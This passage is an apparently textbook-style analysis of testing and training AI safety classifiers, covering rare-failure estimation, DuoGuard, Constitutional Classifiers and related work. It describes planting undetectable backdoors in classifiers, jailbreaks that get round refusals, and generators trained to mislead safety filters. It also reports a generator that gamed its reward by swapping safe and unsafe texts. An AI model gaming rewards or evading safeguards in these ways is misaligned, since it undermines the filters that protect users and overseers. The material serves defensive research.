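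To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million labelled texts with no failures. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. A rate of one in a million may still be too high, because a filter that checks a billion texts a day would fail a thousand times a day.

If the aim is to bound the share of injuries that the filter misses, only injurious texts count towards $n$. Because 2.4 per cent of the snippets in Redwood's stories were injurious, finding three million injurious ones would mean labelling about 120 million snippets.

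Labelling errors make such a test even harder. The two contractors who labelled each test snippet disagreed on 391 of them, almost 200 times the number of injuries that the final classifier missed. A third person settled these cases, but even a tiny share of wrong labels could produce more apparent failures than the classifier's real mistakes do.

The limit also applies only to texts from the distribution the tester sampled. On random stories, the baseline system let through about one injury in 33,000 continuations, but a contractor with the tool needed only 13 minutes to find one. Three million random stories without a failure would not have shown how long an attacker needs to find one.

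### Estimating rare failures

Several groups have looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a simple test with small language models of one to four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words), such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words, and a model "failed" if it predicted one particular token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about four billion inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then tried to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

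One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$ in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference from the original distribution $D$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{failure}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ causes a failure}\}\right]$$

The last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose failures make up one in a million inputs under $D$ and one in ten under $Q$, with each failure 100,000 times as likely under $Q$. A sample of 1,000 inputs from $Q$ then contains about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/100,000, so the estimate is $100 \times (1/100{,}000)/1{,}000$, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find a suitable $Q$, much as an attacker would. The estimate leaves out any kind of failure the search never reaches, so importance sampling needs the same coverage as adversarial training.

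Their other approach, activation extrapolation, does not require finding a failure. It records the numbers the model computes just before its output and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent.

Suppose a failure occurs only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high for one input in 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about ten have a high first part and ten a high second part, but probably none has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million artificial records, of which $10\times10=100$ are failures, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million. The true rate is higher if the parts tend to be high together and lower if they tend not to be.

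In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But they also give an example where extrapolation should do better. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate, at about one in $2^{256}$.

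Developers could also use such estimates in training, by training a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the failures that the search finds become the training examples. With extrapolation, the developer might reduce failures that no generator has produced. Wu and Hilton propose this as a future use but have not shown that it works.

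### Later estimators and forecasts

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models. They point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest events because it found no failures. Extrapolation tended to overestimate.

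Their own method, based on multilevel splitting, breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of possible internal states of the model, discards those furthest from a failure, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly at random. It then repeats this with a stricter cut-off. If a tenth of the population survives each of six rounds, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. These estimates were centred closer to the truth than those from extrapolation, but varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on which errors matter more. When underestimates were treated as much worse than overestimates, as they would be in an audit for catastrophic failures, extrapolation scored better because it tended to overestimate.

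Researchers can even estimate the probability of a rare event without running the network on any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes its averages, variances and more complex statistics. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation would be less accurate than guessing zero. So far, the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

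Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask instead what happens when a language model receives many more queries than its developer tested. Even a query that the model almost always refuses may have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. They measure this probability for each test query and study how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

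Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds with probability $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The negative logarithm (base 10) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this continues, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000, which means the worst of 100,000 queries would succeed 1.7 per cent of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

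These forecasts require test queries from the same distribution as those in use, and a measured probability of a harmful answer to each query. Measuring that probability takes many samples if harmful answers are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed with importance sampling, which draws answers from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and corrects for the difference between those versions and the original. The estimates for 30 per cent of a set of paraphrased harmful requests gave reliable forecasts for the other 70 per cent.

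Applying any of this to the injury filter would require a program that can detect failures automatically. A program can easily check whether a model chose a certain token, but not whether a sentence implies an injury. Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model to classify such events. The estimate would then count only the failures that model detects, and would probably miss the subtle injuries that fool classifiers.

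### Failures that no efficient search can find

Better generators and more testing can't guarantee full coverage for every classifier. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide failures in any classifier so well that no efficient search will find even one. An efficient search is one whose computation does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

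The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Whoever has the key can change almost any input slightly and get whatever answer they want. Without the key, finding an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature. The result assumes that forgery is infeasible, which nobody has proved, though much of the internet's security depends on it.

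A generator for adversarial training is a search procedure, so it would find none of these failures, however many rounds the developer ran. Sampling would not help find them either, because they are far too rare among ordinary inputs. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate on random inputs would be practically zero, and it would give little assurance of safety because the person with the key does not choose inputs at random.

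Someone who reads the classifier's code in this construction might notice that it checks signatures. For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the alteration too. Under other standard assumptions in cryptography and computational complexity, no efficient test can tell the altered network from an unaltered one, even with access to all its parameters and training data. It could therefore be infeasible to distinguish a robust classifier from one that has a failure close to every input.

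A malicious trainer plants these failures. The theorem does not show that honest training produces anything similar, and contractors found failures in Redwood's classifier within minutes. But the theorem does mean that a developer who searches for failures and finds none cannot conclude that there are none without a further assumption, such as that the trainer was honest.

Some protection is possible without finding the failures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a form of randomised smoothing removes the effect of any change to an input that is much smaller than the noise added, even if the classifier was built maliciously. However, more noise makes the answers less accurate, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plant failures that only larger changes trigger.

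## DuoGuard: a language model trained to mislead a safety classifier

Redwood Research's contractors needed many minutes to find each text that the injury filter missed. A language model can write thousands of texts in that time, but the classifier will already label most of them correctly. In *DuoGuard*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write more of the texts that a safety classifier gets wrong, and trained the classifier on those texts in turn. The final version of the paper, *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2026), appeared at the machine learning and statistics conference AISTATS.

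DuoGuard is designed mainly to filter prompts in languages other than English, for which little public safety data exists. The classifier is a version of Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters. It gives each text twelve probabilities, one for each kind of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm, and flags the text if the highest exceeds 0.5. The generator is an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because an ordinary chat model would refuse to write many of the harmful texts the method needs.

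### One round of training

Deng and colleagues first collected about two million labelled texts from public datasets as seed data. English made up 81.4 per cent of the texts, French 8.9, Spanish 5.2 and German 4.5. The data included harmless medical and legal questions that contain alarming words. The researchers also removed some of the harmful texts that contain "kill" or "suicide", so that the classifier would not learn to rely on those words alone.

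Each round then has five steps:

1. *Writing.* The generator receives a seed and writes eight new texts in a chosen language. Its instructions ask for harmful texts if the seed is harmful and for harmless ones if it is harmless.
2. *Checking the labels.* The generator's original model, without the new training, rates how harmful each text is on a scale from 1 to 5. A text from a harmless seed needs a rating of 1 or 2 to stay, and a text from a harmful seed needs at least 3. The researchers also discard refusals and any text that is more than 200 characters longer or shorter than its seed.
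3. *Selecting.* The current classifier labels the remaining texts. Those that it labels differently from the seed join the training data.
4. *Retraining the classifier.* A new classifier trains from scratch on the seeds and all the texts selected so far.
5. *Training the generator.* The generator learns to favour texts that the classifier got wrong over texts that it got right.

The rewrites are much looser than paraphrases. The instructions are to write a new prompt that is inspired by the seed, similar to it in tone and length, subtle, and open to interpretation. Subtle texts are more likely to mislead the classifier, but their labels are less certain.

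To train the generator, the researchers sort the eight rewrites of each seed by two criteria:

| Did the classifier get it wrong? | Does the rating match the seed's label? | Use in training the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Preferred |
| No | Yes | Rejected |
| Yes | No | Rejected, if the seed has no rewrite of the kind in the row above |
| No | No | None |

This step excludes seeds with no preferred rewrite. The third row trains the generator to follow its instructions. Without it, the generator could succeed by writing a friendly greeting instead of a threat, since the classifier would call the greeting harmless while the seed's label was "harmful".

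### Direct preference optimisation

The usual way to train a language model on preferences has two stages. Developers train a second model to predict which of two texts people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce texts that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the second model. It takes a preferred text $w$ and a rejected text $l$ and lowers the loss

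$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\phi(w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\phi(l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\Big)$$

Here $p_\phi$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the generator and a frozen reference model assign to a text, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The two models start out identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta=1$ the expression in brackets becomes $\log 4$, $\sigma$ becomes 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change lowers the loss by the same amount, so $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the generator to the reference model. DuoGuard derives the preferences from the classifier's errors and the ratings, so no person has to compare texts.

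### The best response of each player

Deng and colleagues also analyse an idealised version of the method as a game. The generator can choose any probabilities for the texts it might write, and the classifier can choose any probabilities for the labels:

$$\min_{p_\theta}\;\max_{p_\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

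The generator turns a seed $x$ with the label $y$ into a new text $\tilde x$, and $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the seed's label. The first term is the classifier's average loss. The second term penalises the generator's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model.

To find the generator's best response, hold the classifier fixed and consider one seed. Let $r(\tilde x)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ be the reward for a text, and define a new distribution

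$$q(\tilde x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x)\,e^{r(\tilde x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting $q$ into the generator's objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\phi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi\|p_{\mathrm{ref}})\;=\;\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi\|q)$$

The generator cannot affect $\beta\log Z$. The divergence from $q$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $p_\phi=q$, so $q$ is the best response. Written out in full, it is

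$$p_\phi^{*}(\tilde x\mid x,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x\mid x,y)\;p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$$

The generator therefore starts from the reference model's probabilities and gives more weight to texts that the classifier gets wrong. DPO needs no separate reward model because solving this formula for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(q/p_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and $Z$ cancels when DPO compares two texts from the same seed.

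Suppose the reference model answers a harmful seed with text A 90 per cent of the time and text B 10 per cent of the time. The classifier assigns the label "harmful" a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With $\beta=1$, the weights are $0.9/0.9$ and $0.1/0.1$, so the generator writes each text half the time. With $\beta=0.5$ it writes B 90 per cent of the time, and with $\beta=10$ it writes B only 12 per cent of the time.

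For the classifier's best response, hold the generator fixed. If a text comes from a harmful seed in a share $s$ of the cases in which the generator writes it, and the classifier calls it harmful with probability $p$, the average loss on that text is $-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p=s$. The best classifier is therefore the posterior probability of the seed's label, given the text:

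$$p_\theta^{*}(y\mid\tilde x)=\frac{\sum_x\rho(x,y)\,p_\phi(\tilde x\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\sum_x\rho(x,y')\,p_\phi(\tilde x\mid x,y')}$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the seeds. If the generator writes a certain question three times from harmful seeds for every time it writes it from a harmless one, the best classifier calls the question harmful with a probability of 75 per cent. That is the right answer for the generator's own mix of texts. The right answer for users' questions could be very different, both because their base rates differ and because the seed's label may not fit the new text.

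### The convergence theorem

Deng and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. The objective is concave in the generator's probabilities and convex in the classifier's, so an equilibrium exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

They also prove that if both players keep switching to their best responses, they converge to the equilibrium, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor every two updates. This part of the proof requires several conditions:

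- The seeds and the possible generated texts both form finite sets, and each seed is equally likely.
- The classifier gives either label a probability of at least $\gamma>0$ for every text.
- The generator writes every text in the set with an overall probability of at least $\alpha>0$.
- The normalising number $Z$ is always at least some $\delta>0$.
- The pull toward the reference model is strong enough that

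$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\delta\,\beta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}}<1$$

The assumption of finite sets is reasonable, since any limit on length makes the number of texts finite. The last condition is much harder to meet. If there are 1,000 possible texts, $\alpha$ can't exceed 0.001, because the probabilities add up to 1. With $\gamma=0.01$ and $\delta$ close to 1, as it is when $\beta$ is large, $\beta$ has to exceed about 400,000. At that value, a text whose label the classifier gives a probability of 1 per cent gains only about 0.001 per cent in weight over one whose label it gives 99 per cent. The generator would be almost identical to the reference model, so the training would hardly be adversarial. The problem is far worse for real texts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens.

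The inequality is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the game might converge with a much smaller $\beta$.

Oddly, the condition on the classifier also requires the generator to write every text under both labels. The best classifier's probability for a label is the share of the text's occurrences that carry that label, and this share must be at least $\gamma$ for both labels. A generator that writes an unmistakable threat only from harmful seeds would break the condition.

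### What an equilibrium leaves open

In the formula for the generator's best response, a text with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however badly the classifier would do on it. Rare texts also gain little. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the weight can raise a text's probability by a factor of at most 100, so a text that the reference model writes once in a trillion attempts will still appear at most once in ten billion. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the generator writes every text in the set, but the proof provides no evidence that a real generator does.

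Deng and colleagues' statement that DuoGuard supports 29 languages should be read with care, because the seeds, the generated texts and the tests cover only four. The underlying Qwen model can process all 29.

An equilibrium only means that the classifier does as well as possible on the generator's texts, given their labels. Its error rate can still be high, because even the best classifier will often be wrong if the generator often writes the same text under both labels. The equilibrium also depends on the reference model and the seeds, neither of which has to resemble what users write.

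The practical algorithm differs from the game in most respects:

- The classifier trains on the seeds and on the errors of all earlier rounds. In the game, it responds to the generator's current output alone.
- Selecting the misclassified texts changes the mix, so even a perfect learner would arrive at a different posterior.
- The label check removes texts, and the game contains no such step.
- The generator makes one pass over a set of preference pairs, which brings it some way toward its best response but not necessarily all the way.
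- Both players are neural networks with limited capacity, and the objective is not convex in their parameters.

Deng and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 0.01 when training the generator. In the example with 1,000 texts, the left-hand side of the condition would then exceed $10^{200}$, but it has to be below 1. This comparison is rough, because training on pairs uses only which text won and not the size of the reward. Still, the theorem doesn't cover the training that produced DuoGuard, so the evidence for the method is its test results.

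### What the selected texts added

After the first round, Deng and colleagues compared three training sets by their average F1 score on six public benchmarks:

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 63.3% |
| Seeds and all generated texts | 64.1% |
| Seeds and selected texts | 70.8% |

Adding all the generated texts raised the score by 0.8 points, while adding only the selected ones raised it by 7.5. This is good evidence that the choice of texts matters more than their number. It is weaker evidence that a text is useful because the classifier gets it wrong, since the two sets of generated texts also differ in other ways.

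The larger set apparently went through neither the label check nor the selection, so it probably contained many more wrong labels. It may also have swamped the real data, since eight rewrites for each of two million seeds would be 16 million texts, or eight for every real one. Some of the gain may also come simply from more text in languages that were scarce in the seeds. In the first round, only 13 per cent of the synthetic data was in English, compared with 35 per cent in German, 27 in French and 24 in Spanish. A random sample of checked texts, with the same size and mix of languages as the selected ones, would have separated these explanations.

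The classifier needed training data in languages other than English. When trained on only the English seeds, it scored 51.3 per cent on a French translation of OpenAI's moderation benchmark, and adding the French seeds raised this to 65.2 per cent. The first round of generated texts then greatly improved the scores in Spanish and German, and after the second round both were nearly as high as the French score.

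In Kaushik and colleagues' study of question answering, by contrast, keeping only the examples that fooled a model made performance worse. DuoGuard's selected texts may work better because they fill a known gap and are added to two million ordinary texts, far more than that study used.

On four French test sets, the classifier trained only on seeds was usually confident when it was wrong, which made its errors hard to fix in other ways. It assigned a probability of harm near 0 to most of the harmful texts it missed and near 1 to most of its false alarms. Moving the threshold would have corrected few of these errors. Asking people to label the texts the classifier was unsure about, a common way to reduce labelling, would have missed most of them.

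### Comparison with other guardrails

A guardrail is a safety classifier for the prompts or replies of a language model. Deng and colleagues compared DuoGuard with Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, both of which are larger. These are F1 scores on the English versions of the benchmarks, with model sizes in billions of parameters:

| Benchmark | DuoGuard (0.5) | LlamaGuard 3 (8) | LlamaGuard 3 (1) | ShieldGemma (2) |
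|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3% | 88.4% | 43.4% | 69.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8% | 79.0% | 36.8% | 44.8% |
| ToxicChat | 70.1% | 54.0% | 22.3% | 36.4% |
| BeaverTails | 86.1% | 70.1% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| RTP-LX | 91.7% | 48.5% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| XSafety | 48.5% | 40.5% | 62.3% | 30.6% |
| Average | 74.9% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 43.1% |

DuoGuard has the best average by more than 11 points. But the large LlamaGuard 3 and an older LlamaGuard with 8 billion parameters both score higher on OpenAI's benchmark and on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The small LlamaGuard 3 has the highest score on XSafety in all four languages.

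DuoGuard's lead over the large LlamaGuard 3 comes entirely from ToxicChat, BeaverTails and RTP-LX. On the other three benchmarks, DuoGuard averages 67.2 per cent and LlamaGuard 69.3. DuoGuard's seed data include the training portions of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, so it had learned from texts from the same sources, labelled by the same rules. RTP-LX tests for toxic language, and the seed data also include several collections of toxic comments and hate speech. LlamaGuard has its own list of harms, so some of its low scores may reflect a different labelling rule rather than a failure to recognise harmful texts.

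The seeds alone also explain much of DuoGuard's lead over the smaller guardrails. The classifier trained only on seeds averaged 63.3 per cent, about level with the large LlamaGuard 3 and some 18 points ahead of the small one. The adversarial rounds raised its scores to between 71.9 and 74.9 per cent, depending on the language.

Differences between the underlying language models are an unlikely explanation. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, the base model of the small LlamaGuard 3, on DuoGuard's final data. It averaged 75.7 per cent in English, compared with LlamaGuard's 45.2. A Qwen model three times the size of DuoGuard's, trained on the same data, reached 76.2. The selected texts are therefore at least usable for training classifiers other than the one they misled. How much they helped these models is unknown, because neither was compared with a version trained only on the seeds.

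The tests in French, German and Spanish are also limited because the researchers translated four of the six benchmarks from English. The generator often works from English seeds too. A prompt originally written by a French speaker, with local slang or references, might be harder for the classifier than a translated one.

DuoGuard is also faster than the large version of LlamaGuard 3, taking 16.5 milliseconds per text compared with 58.9. That makes it about 3.6 times as fast, although the paper's abstract gives a factor of 4.5. The speed comes from the classifier's size and design, not from the generator.

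### Wrong labels among the selected texts

Selecting misclassified texts can greatly increase the share of mislabeled texts in the training data, even when the generator seldom makes mistakes. A text joins the training data if the classifier's prediction differs from the seed's label. The two may differ because the classifier is wrong, or because the generator changed the text's true label and the classifier predicted the new label correctly.

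If 50 of 1,000 rewrites (5 per cent) have changed their true label, a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time on any kind of text labels 45 of those 50 correctly. The algorithm selects these 45 because the classifier's labels disagree with the seeds' labels. It also selects the 95 texts that the classifier gets wrong among the 950 whose true label did not change. Of the 140 selected texts, 45 have the wrong label, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5 to 32 per cent.

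With $\eta$ for the share of changed texts and $a$ for the classifier's accuracy, the share of wrong labels among the selected texts is

$$\frac{\eta a}{\eta a+(1-\eta)(1-a)}$$

This share grows as the classifier improves, because it makes fewer real errors while the generator changes as many labels as before. The right-hand column below adds a label check that removes 80 per cent of the changed texts and wrongly removes 10 per cent of the others:

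| Classifier's accuracy | Wrong labels without a check | Wrong labels with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 10% |
| 95% | 50% | 18% |
| 99% | 84% | 54% |

A mislabelled text does more harm here than in an ordinary dataset, because it trains the classifier to get wrong something it had right. The calculation is also somewhat optimistic about the check, because texts that mislead the classifier are often hard for other models too, so a real check will probably remove an unusually large share of the useful texts.

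One of Deng and colleagues' examples shows how hard such cases can be. The generator turned a vulgar English insult into a garbled German sentence about stink bugs, and the algorithm selected it. The researchers present the sentence as an example of the messy language that real users write, but it could also be a failed translation, and it is far from obvious whether a German moderator would remove it. In DuoGuard, the generator's original model rates the text, and it may misread a German phrase in the same way when it writes and when it rates.

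Training the generator can make the problem worse over time. In the earlier example, text B gained weight because the classifier gave its label a probability of only 0.1. B could be a subtle threat that the classifier had missed or a harmless sentence mislabeled "harmful", and the generator's best response is the same in both cases.

### A generator that learned to change the labels

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a classifier with 300 million parameters on three public datasets. They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on examples that were hard for the classifier, used it to generate 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier on those. In a further stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward the language model for texts on which the classifier had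 a high loss.

The table gives the results on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations. The right-hand column is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds:

| Training | F1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Plus texts from the generator trained on hard examples | 57.2% | 78.3% |
| Plus one round of reinforcement learning | 56.6% | 77.6% |
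| Plus a second round | 47.0% | 69.4% |

Ilin and colleagues read the generated texts and found that the generator had begun to write unsafe texts when asked for safe ones, and safe texts when asked for unsafe ones. This is the quickest way to give a good classifier a high loss. Their reward depended only on the loss, whereas DuoGuard also rates each text and can reject those that don't match their label.

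The fall in F1 after the first step probably has another cause, because the area under the curve rose at the same time. The classifier had become better at ranking texts, so a different threshold might have recovered much of the loss. On the three other benchmarks, F1 rose by 2 to 4 points. By the second round of reinforcement learning, both measures on ToxicChat were below their starting values, and changing the threshold would not improve the ranking.

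When choosing hard examples for the generator to learn from, Ilin and colleagues discard the 20 per cent with the highest loss as probable outliers or errors, and keep the rest of those with an above-average loss. This would remove many texts with changed labels, since a good classifier confidently disagrees with the labels they were given. It would also remove the confident mistakes of DuoGuard's first classifier, which most needed correction, because the loss alone does not distinguish them from texts with changed labels.

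Filtering by similarity to real data worked better, at least on this benchmark. The researchers compared each generated text with a small set of real ToxicChat examples and discarded those that were too different. The classifier's F1 rose from 55 per cent with a million unfiltered texts to 77 per cent with the filtered ones. But this method needs real examples from the target setting, and it favours texts like those the developer already has.

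### Debate as a label check

Another way to check labels is by argument. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) generates training data for a company's own rules, such as a ban on revealing employees' locations. It starts from a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples, an approach related to Constitutional Classifiers, which use written rules. A language model lists the ways cases can vary and writes borderline examples for each, half of them meant to break the rule.

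An "advocate" then argues for the intended label and never changes its position, while two "judges" assess the example independently over up to two rounds. The example enters the training data only if both judges agree with the label. Otherwise, their objections go back to the generator, which tries again. In a comparison on texts with human labels, a classifier reached an accuracy of 85 per cent with this check, 58 per cent without any check, and 53 per cent when a single model criticised and revised its own examples.

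That last result suggests that a model can leave its mistakes in place when it reviews its own work. It does not show that DuoGuard's ratings are useless, because rating a text and discarding it is different from rewriting it. The advocate, the judges and the generator in BARRED were all GPT-5-mini, so the benefit came from their different roles, and a weakness they all share would still go unnoticed.

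BARRED has no adversary in DuoGuard's sense, because the classifier's errors never influence what the generator writes. The test results also show that generated texts can be easier to classify than real ones. The classifier scored 85 per cent on human-labelled texts but 99 per cent on generated texts whose labels a person had checked. A developer who tested only on generated texts would have expected 1 error per 100 real texts instead of 15.

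### Generators that aim for realistic text

Other designs put more weight on realistic output. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) adapts the generative adversarial network to hate speech. Each kind of toxic text, such as racism or sexism, has its own small network that generates examples. A discriminator classifies real and generated texts by kind of toxicity, or as neutral or fake.

On odd training steps, each generator is trained to move its sentences away from neutral sentences supplied by a large language model, which is meant to preserve the label. On even steps, it is trained to make the discriminator classify its sentences as real examples of their kind, which is meant to keep the text close to real data. Li, Fillies and Paschke use the large model only for neutral text because commercial models tend to refuse to write toxic text or to tone it down.

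Classifiers trained with these additional texts had a higher average F1 on four hate-speech datasets than classifiers trained with other ways of adding data. The generators can make a rare class more common in the training data, but, as in other generative adversarial networks, they are not rewarded for finding the final classifier's errors.

An earlier project, *ToxiGen* (2022), attacked classifiers without training the generator. Its dataset contains more than 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences for each group. Many of the toxic sentences contain no slurs. Its method, ALICE, uses a toxicity classifier to steer a language model's word choices toward sentences that the classifier gets wrong. Additional training on the dataset improved existing classifiers on three collections of human-written text. Because steering affects only the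 sentence in progress, the generator cannot drift over many rounds as Apple's did, but it also doesn't get better at finding errors.

People judged 90.5 per cent of a sample of *ToxiGen*'s sentences to be human-written. Looking human is a weaker property than being close to the deployment distribution, since a sentence can look human and still be one that no user of a given chatbot would type. *Backprompting* (2025) aims for the stronger property in filters that detect health advice, by generating texts that resemble a language model's output in actual use.

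## Constitutional Classifiers: training data written from rules and tested by paid attackers

DuoGuard's generator learned from the classifier's mistakes, and its labels came from seed texts. Anthropic starts from written rules instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for the company's language model, Claude. A language model writes the filters' training data by following a constitution, which is a list of permitted and forbidden content.

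The filters are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but prompting techniques called jailbreaks can often get round this training. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. They reason that a non-expert would need detailed, reliable help with nearly all of the many steps in a dangerous project.

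They illustrate this with a 50-step process. Someone with full help from an unguarded model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and so completes the process about 8 per cent of the time. If the filters cut the help to what the best attacker in the first test obtained, the chance of success falls to 77 per cent for each step and about 2 in a million for all 50. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake, so the exact figures mean little. But it shows why such a filter can be useful even if some answers get through.

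### From rules to training data

The rules for chemical weapons forbid a short list of subjects, such as producing or acquiring the most strictly controlled chemicals. The much longer list of permitted subjects covers harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking; harmless subjects outside chemistry, such as gardening advice; and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake identity card. The last group is permitted because this filter only has to detect chemical weapons content.

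The training data come from five sources:

1. *Questions.* A version of Claude that Anthropic trained to be helpful without refusing writes questions for every category in the rules.
2. *Answers.* The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to the questions. Another model then removes any accidental refusals.
3. *Rewriting.* Language models and simple programs translate the texts, paraphrase them or put them into the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several such changes.
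4. *Automated attacks.* A language model receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones, including long conversations.
5. *Harmless text.* A fixed pool of ordinary questions and answers, which Anthropic collected from contractors and not from its users, holds down false alarms.

Each synthetic text gets its label from the category it was written for, so whether the label is correct depends on the model following its instructions and on the rewriting preserving the meaning. Written rules make the labelling criteria explicit, which is an advantage over combining public datasets that define harm differently. When the rules change, the developer can generate new data without asking people to label everything again. Coverage depends on which categories and kinds of rewriting people thought to include.

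The classifier's errors influence the training data mainly through the developers, who revise the rules when they find a weakness. In early experiments, for example, they reduced false alarms by adding permitted categories that the previous classifier had tended to refuse. The generator is not trained with a reward for misleading the classifier.

### Scoring a reply while it is being written

One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks Claude's reply. After each token of the reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as this score exceeds a threshold. Chatbots display a reply as they produce it, so a filter that waited for the end would either delay every answer or act after the user had already seen the harmful text.

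In training, every partial reply gets the label of the complete one. The loss adds up the errors at all positions, plus a term for predicting the next token that keeps the model from drifting too far from ordinary language. If $z_\tau$ is the classifier's raw output after token $\tau$ and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability, the score that enters the loss at position $t$ is

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)\;+\;\omega\,\max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

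The first part is the current estimate, and the second is the highest estimate so far. The second part matches how the filter works in use, because a single high score ends the reply and a later low score cannot restart it.

If the classifier's estimate for a harmless ten-token reply is 0.40 at the third token and 0.02 everywhere else, the classification loss is 0.69 with the current estimates alone ($\omega=0$). With the running maximum ($\omega=1$), the 0.40 counts again at every later position and the loss is 4.13, which trains the classifier to avoid brief false alarms. The running maximum can also make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring position affects the adjustment, so Sharma and colleagues start with $\omega=0$ and raise it gradually to 1.

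A filter could flag a harmful reply but stop it too late. To check for this, the researchers cut off each blocked reply where its score first passed the threshold and had a language model judge the text before the cut. In a test of 10,000 attacks, 117 of these fragments, or 1.17 per cent of all attempts, already contained harmful information.

### Amount, variety and quality of the data

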